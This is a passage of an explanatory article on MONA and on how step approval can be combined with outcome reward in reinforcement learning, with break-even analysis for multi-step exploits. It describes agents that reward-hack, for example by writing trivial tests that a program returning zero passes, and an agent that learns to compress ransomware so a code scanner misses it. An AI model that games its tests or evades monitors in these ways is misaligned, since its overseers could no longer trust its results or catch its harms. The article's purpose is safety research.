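# Mixing step approval with outcome reward in reinforcement learning

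## Step approval, outcome reward and exploits that take several steps

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, the agent, by giving it numerical rewards for what it does and adjusting it so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward can depend on the final result of a whole task, such as whether a program runs or a restaurant confirms a booking. It can also depend on the opinion of an overseer, either a person or another AI model, who judges each step. One reason to combine the two is that final results can reveal good strategies that an overseer would never have thought of. However, an agent that gets even part of its reward from final results may learn to cheat across several steps in a way that the overseer does not catch, and it is not obvious how small that part has to be before the risk goes away.

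### The basic terms, with one example

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studies a coding task that shows the problem in its simplest form. The agent, a language model, receives a programming problem in plain English. It first writes a set of tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. Then it writes the program, and the tests are used to evaluate it. Nobody supplies better tests during training, so the agent can influence its own score.

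An episode is one run through the task. A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to, so this episode has two steps. The policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each situation (for a language model, the network itself). The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted.

The coding task has two kinds of reward. The first is step approval, in which an overseer rewards a single step for how useful it looks, without seeing what it later leads to. Here, the overseer reads the tests and scores them for validity and correctness. The second is an outcome reward, which comes from the final result of the episode. Here, it is the share of tests that the finished program passes.

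Training then has to settle which actions get credit for which rewards, the problem of credit assignment. Ordinary RL credits every action with all the reward that follows it. In state $s_i$ it aims for the action

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways the episode might continue. The second term is where planning comes from. Writing the tests earns credit for the tests' own score and also for whatever the program scores afterwards. Most of the time a designer wants exactly this, because it is how an agent learns that a dull early move pays off later.

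### Exploits in one step and in several

An agent can earn high reward in a way that its designer would reject if they understood it, which is usually called reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues divide it into two kinds. In the first, a single-step exploit, the agent takes one undesired action and gets a high reward for it. At the second step of the coding task, for instance, it can write a program that recognises each test input and returns a hard-coded answer. A chatbot that flatters its user in a single reply is another example.

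A multi-step exploit is an undesired strategy that reaches a high return through two or more steps, all of which are needed and none of which is enough alone. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. The problem asks for a program that counts something in a list. The agent writes only a test in which the list is empty and the answer is zero, then writes a program that always returns zero. The test is correct, and the program passes it. Both steps are needed because the program would fail a thorough set of tests, and the easy test earns no pass marks until a program passes it. Writing the easy test is the setup step, which is an early step that raises the return only because of what a later step does.

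In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain why they worry more about exploits that take several steps. Over several steps, an agent has more ways to undermine the evaluation and can reach situations so unfamiliar that people no longer know how to judge them. A single action can also do less damage. The post presents these points as assumptions, and the experiments do not test them.

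### Why rewarding each step is not enough

Scoring the tests separately looks like a fix. As long as ordinary RL assigns the credit, it can fail even when the overseer judges well. Here is the coding task with invented numbers and no discounting:

| First step | Approval for the tests | Outcome reward for the program | Credit to the first step under ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
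| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The overseer rightly prefers the thorough tests. Ordinary RL still trains the agent to write trivial ones, because it also credits the first step with the later outcome reward. Trivial tests earn 0.4 more of that reward, which outweighs the 0.1 they lose in approval.

Process supervision rewards the individual steps of a solution. Farquhar and colleagues argue that, with ordinary credit assignment, it favours a process that looks good and also ends in a high outcome reward, so the agent can still learn bad strategies that no overseer can detect. In their experiments, ordinary RL learned such strategies and their own method did not, although both used the same rewards. Dropping the outcome reward but keeping ordinary credit assignment would not be enough, because the agent could use early steps to make later approval easier to get.

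Lindner told Filan that some people once used "process supervision" for exactly the method in his paper, but that the term's meaning has since changed. An older Alignment Forum post, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, has had "MONA" in its title since 2025 because it was about the earlier meaning. People who now train reasoning models with process supervision typically reward individual steps and still optimise the sum of the rewards. Results about process supervision in recent language models are therefore usually about ordinary RL with extra rewards.

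### The MONA objective

Myopic training credits each action only with the reward for its own step, which amounts to setting $\gamma=0$ in the formula above. By itself this can produce an agent with no useful foresight. If the tests earned nothing at the first step, nothing would teach the agent to write good ones. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, puts the foresight into the reward instead:

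$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the invented example, only the approval column now counts at the first step, so the thorough tests score higher, at 0.9 compared with 0.8.

This objective still includes outcome reward. The program's test score is the immediate reward for the last step, and it trains the agent to write programs that pass. MONA only prevents that score from being credited to the earlier step of writing the tests.

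For this to work, the overseer must not base approval on the action's actual results. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues allow almost any other basis, including the agent's own explanation of its action, a large forecasting exercise, or thousands of hours of human research into the likely consequences. They rule out step rewards worked out backwards from results, because those reintroduce outcome reward.

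The paper's main theorem is about the agent's incentives, and its proof uses a causal influence diagram. This is a graph whose arrows run from the agent's decision, through the states it affects, to the rewards that count for that decision. The agent has a control incentive on a state or reward if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that item, to a reward that counts. Under ordinary RL, such paths run through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. Under MONA, it has one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval for that step, because later rewards do not count for this decision even though the agent still receives them.

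Given the diagram, the proof takes a few lines, and the conclusion depends mostly on whether the diagram is correct. If approval actually depended on later states, the diagram would need more arrows and the conclusion would no longer follow. "Incentive" here means only what the training objective favours, and a trained network can have habits that its objective never favoured.

### What the method leaves open

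Exploits that fit within a single step are still possible under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues saw agents hard-code the expected outputs, and removed the incentive to do so by penalizing long programs. An agent under MONA also still has an incentive to win approval by fooling the overseer within the step, for example with a persuasive but wrong argument for its action. Step size therefore matters, and Lindner advised Filan to choose the largest step within which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan from which recovery would be impossible.

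There is no guarantee against multi-step exploits either. Each step toward one may happen to look best to the overseer. The agent might also reason about its own situation and choose an action that commits its later selves to some goal, even though training doesn't reward this. Lindner said that he and his co-authors found no set of assumptions they were happy with that would give a strong theoretical guarantee.

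Filan pressed two objections. One, from the researcher Richard Ngo, is that an overseer may approve the first paragraph of a book by imagining the finished book and liking it, without noticing that the finished book is propaganda. Myopic training then rewards the exploit because the overseer's approval rests on a mistaken forecast. Lindner agreed that a policy of this kind can be optimal under MONA, but he said training is unlikely to reach it, because the first moves towards it would mostly look odd to the overseer and get less reward than ordinary work.

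Filan also objected that if the overseer in the coding task checked only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would score the same, and myopic training would favour neither. Lindner conceded this. He thought the model's initial habits would probably still lead it to write sensible tests, and he suspected that the language model scoring the tests gave thorough ones slightly higher scores despite its instructions. The team did not run the experiment with scores based only on correctness. So MONA's success in this task may be partly due to a small preference that nobody designed or measured, and outcome reward could easily outweigh that preference once the reward flows back to the first step.

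### Why anyone would add outcome reward

Approval can only teach an agent actions whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which at first looked like a blunder to top players. MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA agents will, almost by definition, earn less observed reward than agents trained with ordinary RL, because only ordinary RL optimises the total observed reward.

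How much ability this gives up depends on the overseer. The paper proves that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the value of an action under the best possible policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the action's value under that expert's policy. Lindner places MONA on a range between imitation, which is safe but limited, and full outcome training. He is optimistic about the middle of that range because judging is easier than inventing, and he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he could not have written. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought Move 37 a weak example for a related reason, since the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. Some openings discovered by Go programs suit the argument better, because people needed perhaps ten more moves to see the point. Filan proposed training a Go program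 on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it would surpass its teacher. This would be a good experiment, and neither man knew of anyone who had done it.

Measurements of this performance loss are poor. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced perfect approval with approval from a trained classifier in a small gridworld from the original paper. The best such agent never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the published agent with perfect approval. Heath attributes the gap to too little optimisation. The comparison cannot show how much of it comes from weaker approval, because he trained the agent for 1,536 steps and the original experiments used about a million.

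Lindner expects that collecting good approval will probably cost more than myopic training saves in computation. An automatic check on the final result is often nearly free, and that alone would tempt a developer to use it. In some of his experiments, though, approval also helped the agent find good first steps sooner.

### The case for keeping it small

Farquhar and colleagues, however, "advocate limiting outcome-based rewards". Developers today mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which works only while somebody can notice it. In the paper's example, an agent learns to make money by sending ransomware, and a scanner on outgoing code catches it. If training then penalises the agent whenever the scanner fires, but still rewards every earlier step for the eventual profit, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and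 colleagues compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. Under MONA, compressing the code brings no immediate benefit unless the overseer sees some reason to approve it.

"Limiting" is less precise than "removing", and the paper does not quantify it. It discusses two ways of moving between MONA and ordinary RL: letting credit reach back over more steps, and letting approval depend more on outcomes. Neither is the same as putting a small weight on outcome reward.

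In early 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised practical doubts in the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. He first asked whether an agent that uses a computer would just learn actions that please its judges but accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that for systems of modest ability he expected nothing worse than some wasted clicks, because an overseer who wrongly approves one click can approve the correction next. Another commenter added that a person's judgment of the result of a task lasting weeks is surely easier to manipulate than their judgment of one step. That reply is persuasive on safety but does less to show that the agent would perform well, and Shah declined to predict how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

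Kokotajlo then asked why companies had not already adopted the method if it works. Shah said that it was tricky for him to speculate in public because he worked at one of them, but he did not believe any laboratory was competent enough to have used every good idea. He added that MONA often lowers observed reward and that he saw little serious reward hacking at the time for it to prevent, so a developer probably would not want it yet. The paper likewise recommends better monitoring for the systems that existed when it was written. This explains why companies had not adopted MONA, but it does not settle whether MONA would be competitive, which was what Kokotajlo had asked.

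He had also asked whether MONA just means using process feedback and no outcome feedback. Shah answered that it also means not passing rewards back to earlier steps, and that this is a partly separate choice. A developer can reward steps and still pass those rewards back, as most process supervision does, or use an outcome reward and confine it to the last step, as MONA does in the coding task.

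## Ways to combine approval with outcome reward

Rewarding steps and passing later rewards back to earlier steps are separate choices, so "mostly approval, plus a little outcome reward" could describe several training schemes that differ in how much credit an early step gets for what happens later. Some give the agent a reason to plan ahead even when the outcome reward has zero weight.

To compare them, add a step to the coding task, so that the agent writes a plan, then the tests, then the program. The overseer scores each step as it happens and can see the earlier ones. The outcome reward $R$ is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Here are two ways the episode might go, with invented numbers:

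| First step | Approval of plan | Approval of tests | Approval of program | Average outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow plan | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Full plan | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The narrow plan reduces the problem to an easy case without making this explicit. The overseer likes it less than the full plan, but the tests then fit the plan and the program always passes them. In the formulas below, $a_t$ is the approval for step $t$, $T$ is the last step, $C_t$ is the credit that step $t$ receives, and the outcome weight $\lambda$ multiplies the outcome reward when approval has weight 1. The examples use $\lambda=0.1$.

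### Reward mixing

Reward mixing adds approval and weighted outcome into one reward and leaves the credit to ordinary RL. Each step gets its own approval, every later approval and the weighted outcome:

$$C_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}a_k+\lambda R$$

In the narrow-plan episode, the plan gets 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 2.1. The tests get 1.7 and the program gets 0.8.

The narrow plan gets very little of its credit from the outcome. With $\lambda=0$ it would still get 2.0, while the full plan would get 1.9, even though the overseer prefers the full plan. The narrow plan scores higher because it makes the tests and the program easier to approve, so reward mixing is not myopic even at $\lambda=0$. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on language-model agents, argues more generally that when training maximises the sum of step rewards, the best behaviour depends on the cumulative value of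 each action, "not isolated step scores".

The same paper discusses potential-based shaping, a way of adding step rewards that leaves the outcome-optimal actions unchanged. A developer who trusts the outcome check would want that guarantee. But if an exploit earns the highest outcome reward, it will still be optimal after shaping.

A published version of reward mixing comes from Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*. Their agent searches Wikipedia in its first turn and answers a question in its second. They train on advantages, which measure how far a reward lies above or below the average for a group of comparable attempts. Turn $k$ of $K$ receives

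$$A_k=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}A^{I}_{l}+\alpha^{\,K-k}A^{O}$$

where $A^I$ is the advantage for a turn's own reward, $A^O$ is the advantage for the outcome, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ this is reward mixing with equal weights. Lowering $\alpha$ shrinks later step rewards along with the outcome, so a developer cannot use it to turn down the outcome alone. The step rewards also come from feedback on the search tool, and nobody forecasts how useful a search will be.

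Wei and colleagues compared this with a cruder method that adds up all the rewards at the end and credits every step with the total. In the coding example, all three steps would get 2.1, so the program would get credit for the approval of a plan that was already written. The agent gave exactly the right answer about 50% of the time with per-turn credit and 33% with the total. Credit assignment may not explain the whole gap, because the per-turn method also standardises the step and outcome rewards separately.

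Published weights often need converting before anyone can compare them. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trains a small language model on mathematics with the reward $w\,R_{\text{process}}+(1-w)\,R_{\text{outcome}}$, where the process reward is the share of correct steps in the solution. Dividing by $w$ gives the process reward a weight of 1 and the outcome reward a weight of $\lambda=(1-w)/w$. The paper's three mixtures, with $w$ at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, therefore have outcome weights of about 0.11, 1 and 9.

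The coding experiment in *MONA* needs the same conversion. Farquhar and colleagues weighted the reward for writing tests at 0.1 relative to the reward for the program, so the outcome weight in the ordinary-RL half of the experiment was about 10. Their result shows that outcome reward can teach the exploit when it dominates the mixture, but it does not show that a small share can.

### Update mixing

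Update mixing keeps approval where the overseer gave it. Each step gets credit for its own approval and for the weighted outcome, but not for later approvals:

$$C_t=a_t+\lambda R$$

| Credit in the narrow-plan episode, $\lambda=0.1$ | Plan | Tests | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward mixing | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Update mixing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

At $\lambda=0$ the narrow plan gets 0.4 and the full plan gets 0.6, so training favours the plan that the overseer prefers. This scheme is myopic without the outcome term, because later events can affect the credit for an early step only through $\lambda R$. Update mixing is therefore the cleaner design for studying the effect of a small outcome weight.

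It still differs slightly from MONA at $\lambda=0$, because passing the tests no longer adds any reward. To start from MONA and add a little outcome reward, a developer would keep the outcome reward at full weight on the last step and apply $\lambda$ only to the earlier steps.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use this form of credit in a method called iStar. Each action receives

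$$A(a_t)=A^{E}(\tau)+\alpha A^{S}(a_t)$$

where $A^E$ is the outcome advantage for the whole episode $\tau$ and $A^S$ is the advantage for that step's own score. Here $\alpha$ multiplies the step term, so the outcome weight is $1/\alpha$ before any adjustment for the scale of the two rewards. Nothing in the formula adds up later step scores.

However, iStar's step scores are not approval in MONA's sense. They come from a process reward model, a learned model that scores intermediate steps. This model learns from pairs of episodes in which one had a better outcome than the other. A step scores highly if the model gives it a higher probability than the agent's previous policy did. If narrow plans tend to precede success, the model can learn to favour them. Removing $A^E$ would therefore leave outcome information in the training, through the kind of step reward that MONA rules out.

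The formula for another method, GiGPO, looks almost identical. *ARLArena* (2026) describes GiGPO as adding a weighted step advantage to the episode's advantage, but the step advantage is calculated using the discounted return from that step onwards, so it includes later rewards even though it looks local. *PRPO* (2026) is closer to update mixing, since it centres the process reward for each piece of text and then shifts it by the outcome advantage.

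*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried a method closer to MONA's credit assignment, giving outcome reward only to the text of the answer and process reward only to the reasoning before it. A second attempt gave the reasoning a weighted mixture of both. Neither provided a useful learning signal on either dataset with any of three model sizes. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of designing good rewards for each step, and reports that even plausible ones worked only for a particular kind of task. These results suggest that good approval is hard to design, but they provide little evidence about exploits.

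### Alternation

A developer can also leave the two rewards separate and alternate between them, using approval alone for some training updates and outcome reward alone for others. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the updates use outcome reward. Let $g_A$ and $g_R$ be the directions in which approval and outcome reward push the network's parameters, and let $\eta$ be the size of each update. If the updates are small enough that these directions barely change over $N$ of them, the total movement is

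$$\eta N\big[(1-f)\,g_A+f\,g_R\big]=\eta N(1-f)\Big[g_A+\frac{f}{1-f}\,g_R\Big]$$

The second bracket is the direction for a mixed objective with outcome weight

$$\lambda=\frac{f}{1-f}$$

One outcome update in ten gives $\lambda=0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11. One in a hundred gives about 0.01, and an even split gives 1. In the narrow-plan episode, each of the nine approval updates credits the plan, tests and program with 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, and the outcome update credits each of them with 1. Averaged over the ten updates, the credits are 0.46, 0.91 and 0.73. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.51, 1.01 and 0.81, the same credits as update mixing at $\lambda=0.11$.

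This assumes that the approval updates are myopic. If they pass later approvals back to earlier steps, alternation approximates reward mixing instead and has the same problem at $f=0$.

The equivalence comes from a first-order calculation, not from experiments on approval and outcome reward. Multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, has a similar idea. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, mentions earlier work that called loss weighting "implicit task scheduling".

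Long blocks break the equivalence because the network changes during each block. One outcome update after every nine approval updates gives the same fraction as 100 outcome updates after every 900 approval updates, but during the block of 100, no approval updates counteract the outcome updates. The agent may learn to finish the exploit at the later steps. This increases the reward for the narrow plan, which leads the agent to practice finishing the exploit more. By the end of the block, $g_A$ and $g_R$ may be quite different from what they were at the start.

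RL makes this worse because the agent generates its own training data. If the agent is writing the narrow plan almost every time by the end of an outcome block, the next approval block will contain hardly any full plans to reward, because approval can only favour the full plan if the agent still tries both. The stopping point also matters, since the same schedule could end just after 900 approval updates or just after 100 outcome updates.

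*TAPO* (2026) uses a similar schedule. It trains language-model agents with ordinary RL updates and, at a fixed interval, adds an update that trains them to predict the consequences of actions. A shorter interval gives the prediction training more influence. *TAPO* has a different purpose and a different second training signal from those discussed here, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not test whether alternation teaches exploits.

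### Gates

A gate makes one reward depend on the other. Three simple forms are

$$C_t=a_t+\lambda R\,\mathbf{1}[a_t\ge b],\qquad C_t=R\,(a_t+\lambda),\qquad C_t=R\prod_{k=1}^{T}a_k$$

The first method counts outcome reward for a step only if the step's approval reaches a threshold $b$ (the symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise). The second counts approval only if the final result is correct. The third multiplies everything together and credits each step with the product.

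| Credit in the narrow-plan episode | Plan | Tests | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome counts if approval is at least 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Approval counts if the outcome is correct | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Everything multiplied | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, an approval bar of 0.5 does what a safety-minded developer would want. The narrow plan scores below the bar and loses its outcome credit, while the full plan would keep it. But the protection depends entirely on the overseer's score, because a setup step that scores 0.5 gets the full $\lambda R$.

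*SAIL-RL* (2025) implements this kind of gate by multiplying three scores. It trains models that handle images and text to decide when a question needs reasoning, and it scores that decision, the quality of the reasoning and the answer. The product is zero for a lucky guess that skips necessary reasoning and for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, so approval and outcome each gate the other.

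Other methods put the gate only on the step rewards. This is sensible because process reward models give noisy scores, which can lead to severe reward hacking during RL, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. *H²R* (2026) gives a correct mathematical solution 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its process score, and an incorrect solution zero. With that gate, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 45.65% accuracy. Softening the gate reduced accuracy to 41.30%, and removing it reduced accuracy to 39.13%. Without the gate, 34.2% of incorrect solutions had high process scores.

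These figures concern the opposite problem from the narrow plan, because the model's steps looked good but led to a wrong answer. Mathematical answers are also easy to check. When the agent can influence the outcome check, the gate can favour the exploit. In the invented example, even with $\lambda=0$, the narrow plan earns $0.4\times1.0=0.40$ and the full plan earns $0.6\times0.6=0.36$ on average. With everything multiplied, the gap widens, with the narrow plan earning 0.25 and the full plan 0.15. Setting the outcome's separate weight to zero doesn't remove its influence, because the outcome now decides whether the agent gets its approval at all.

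The stated weights can understate the effect of the outcome. *StructReward* (2026) gives a correct answer a weight of 0.25, one third of the 0.75 it gives to the match between the model's steps and a reference. But the step term counts only if the answer is correct, and a consistency bonus can increase it by 15%. If the steps are perfect and the full bonus applies, changing the answer from wrong to right adds $0.25+0.75\times1.15$, or about 1.11.

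Some gates scale a reward gradually instead of switching it on or off. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, uses a smooth gate on rewards for an agent's behaviour, because a hard one leaves almost nothing to learn from when nearly every attempt fails. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) scales the process reward for correct solutions with the share of attempts that succeed, so only outcome reward remains when every attempt fails. *VeriGate* (2026) instead uses step scores only where the outcome check gives no learning signal. If an exploit succeeds on some attempts at a problem and honest work fails on others, the check gives a signal, so approval has no effect.

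Multiplication also has the practical weakness that a single zero factor makes the whole reward zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) avoids this by keeping every penalty factor in its step-quality formula above zero. That helps training, but if an approval gate were changed in the same way, a badly rated setup step could still receive some outcome reward.

### Weights, discounts and cut-offs

An outcome weight scales down the outcome reward $R$ by the same factor for every step. A discount factor $\gamma$ scales it down more for steps further from the end, so step $t$ of $T$ gets $\gamma^{T-t}R$. A cut-off gives a step full credit for rewards within a certain distance and none for rewards beyond it.

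Farquhar and colleagues describe a cut-off called M-step myopia, which lies between MONA and ordinary RL:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_\pi\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}r^I(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]+r^A\big(s_{i+M+1},\pi(s_{i+M+1})\big)\Big)$$

The agent optimises the rewards from now until $M$ steps later, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after that. With an outcome reward of 1 at the end of the three-step episode, the outcome credit for each step would be:

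| Method | Plan | Tests | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome weight of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Discount factor of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cut-off with $M=1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MONA | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Discounting can make distant rewards tiny. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.5% of its value. Discounting is much less effective against an exploit whose parts are close together, and it is uncommon in language-model training. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), developers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1 because the episodes have finite length.

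With a cut-off of $M=1$, the plan gets credit for the reward on the tests but no direct credit for the program's result. The program's result still affects how the agent learns to write those tests, so it can influence the plan indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues say that the effects of this coupling are hard to predict, though probably milder than those of optimising the whole episode directly. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In an example they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out badly later.

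Still, only the cut-off gives a distant reward a direct weight of exactly zero. If the overseer scores the narrow and full plans equally, any positive outcome weight under update mixing makes the narrow plan the better choice, although with a weight as small as 0.000001 the agent might take a very long time to learn the difference. If the overseer prefers the full plan, that plan still scores higher overall when the outcome weight is small enough. How small depends on how strongly the overseer prefers it and how much more outcome reward the narrow plan gets.

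## When a small outcome weight makes an exploit pay

Whether an exploit earns more total reward than honest work depends on two quantities. The approval margin, $\Delta$, is how much more approval the honest step receives than the setup step. The outcome gain, $g$, is how much more outcome reward the completed exploit earns than honest work.

The break-even formulas below follow from the credit formulas already given, and the examples use invented numbers, not experimental results. The formulas describe only the optimum, the behaviour that scores best under the training objective. Training may take a very long time to reach it, or may never reach it.

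### One setup step

Take an exploit with a single setup step, which the agent can then complete without losing any more approval. The setup step costs $\Delta$ in approval and brings in $\lambda g$ of weighted outcome reward. It beats the honest step when $\lambda g>\Delta$, so the break-even weight is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\Delta}{g}$$

With $\Delta=0.05$ and $g=0.5$, the break-even weight is 0.1. At a weight of 0.08, the setup step gains 0.04 from outcome reward and loses 0.05 in approval, so honest work is still best. At 0.12, it gains 0.06, so the exploit is best. Reward mixing and update mixing give the same result here because the later steps have no difference in approval to pass back.

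In the earlier two-step coding example, the margin between thorough and trivial tests is 0.1 and the outcome gain is 0.4, so the break-even weight is 0.25.

Whether a weight of 0.1 is small or large therefore depends on the margin. If $\Delta$ were 0.005 in the first example, 0.1 would be ten times too large. The scale of the scores also matters, because an overseer who marks out of 10 instead of out of 1 multiplies both $\Delta$ and $\lambda^*$ by ten without changing the task.

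The sign of the margin matters even more than its size:

| Overseer's view of the setup step | $\Delta$ | $\lambda^*$ when $g=0.5$ | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it | 0.05 | 0.1 | Honest work at any weight below 0.1 |
| Is indifferent | 0 | 0 | The exploit at any positive weight |
| Prefers it | −0.05 | −0.1 | The exploit, even with no outcome reward |

If the overseer prefers the setup step, removing the outcome reward altogether doesn't help, because approval alone is enough to teach the exploit.

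A real task also offers more than one exploit, and as the outcome weight rises, the exploit with the lowest ratio of margin to gain becomes worthwhile first. Suppose one exploit has a margin of 0.2 and a gain of 0.5, and another has a margin of 0.02 and a gain of 0.4. Their break-even weights are 0.4 and 0.05. A developer who had measured only the first might think a weight of 0.1 was cautious, even though it exceeds the second exploit's break-even weight. An overseer who spots bad steps well on average can still have a low break-even weight, because the agent needs only one bad step that the overseer marks down slightly.

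### Several setup steps

Now suppose the exploit needs three setup steps, each with a margin of 0.05, and the outcome gain is still 0.5. Reward mixing includes later approval in the return of earlier steps, so the return of the first setup step also reflects the approval lost at the second and third. The total loss is 0.15, and the exploit increases the return only if the outcome weight is above $0.15/0.5=0.3$.

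Under update mixing, only a step's own loss counts against it. The third setup step loses 0.05 and gains $0.5\lambda$, so it is worth taking when the outcome weight $\lambda$ is above 0.1. If the agent will take the third step, the same comparison applies to the second, and then to the first. The whole exploit is therefore worthwhile above the same weight.

| Setup step | Approval still to lose | Weight needed under reward mixing | Weight needed under update mixing |
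|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Update mixing can allow an exploit that reward mixing rules out, even though it looks like the more myopic design. Its approval term is myopic but its outcome term isn't, so each setup step gets credit for the whole outcome gain while counting only its own loss of approval. At a weight of 0.2, the complete exploit gains 0.1 in weighted outcome and loses 0.15 in approval, so reward mixing rules it out. Under update mixing, each of the three steps gains 0.1 and loses 0.05, so all three go ahead.

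The difference grows with the length of the exploit. With ten such setup steps, the break-even weight is 1 under reward mixing and still 0.1 under update mixing. If the margins differ from step to step, the general formulas are

$$\lambda^*_{\text{reward mixing}}=\frac{\sum_k\Delta_k}{g},\qquad \lambda^*_{\text{update mixing}}=\frac{\max_k\Delta_k}{g}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the margin at step $k$. They assume that one honest step anywhere gives up the whole outcome gain. Keeping the outcome reward at full weight on the last step, as MONA does, and applying $\lambda$ only to earlier ones gives the setup steps the same break-even weight as update mixing.

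A commenter under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA to an economic model in which each generation maximises its own utility while predicting what later generations will do. The comparison fits update mixing fairly well, because each generation takes a small loss, ignores the losses it leaves to its successors, and gets full credit for the final reward. It also suggests why an agent might be slow to find the exploit, since no generation gains by starting it unless later ones continue.

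Reward mixing has its own weakness partway through an episode. At an outcome weight of 0.25, the agent would never begin the three-step exploit. But if a user's request or a random action had already supplied the first setup step, the agent would lose only 0.10 of approval by finishing, so finishing would be its best choice.

Reward mixing also loses its advantage when an early setup step makes later steps look better. The narrow plan in the earlier example wins under reward mixing even with no outcome reward, while its break-even weight under update mixing is $0.2/0.4=0.5$. A developer choosing between the two schemes would have to know how the overseer will score the steps that follow a setup step.

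### Approval that cancels out

One natural way to give approval is to have the overseer rate progress on the task after each step and use the improvement in that rating as the step's approval. Reward mixing offers no protection at any weight with this method, even though it looks harmless and researchers who design extra rewards have good reason to like it.

Klassen (2016) uses a bicycle example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* to show why an agent might favour an exploit. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the rider can collect more reward by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment, where an agent learning to ride drove in circles with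 a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Subtracting 3 whenever the rider moves back removes the incentive to circle.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, its potential, to every state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the reward

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

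Then every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it, and the other way round. The proof, as Klassen presents it, subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines the best achievable return. Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ be the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the reward is $R$. The subtraction gives

$$Q^*_{R+F}(s,a)=Q^*_R(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

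The potential $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the agent's next action, so the ranking of actions does not change. Without discounting, the formula also requires the potential to be zero once the episode has ended. Any other fixed value would still preserve the ranking, because it shifts every episode's total by the same amount.

Put weighted outcome reward in the place of $R$ and approval in the place of $F$. Multiplying outcome reward by a positive $\lambda$ doesn't change which policies earn most of it, and by the theorem, adding the approval doesn't either. So every positive outcome weight has the same optimum as training on outcome reward alone. In the coding task, suppose the overseer rates progress at 0.2 before the agent starts and always at 1 when the program is finished:

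| | Plan | Tests | Program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan, progress after the step | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | |
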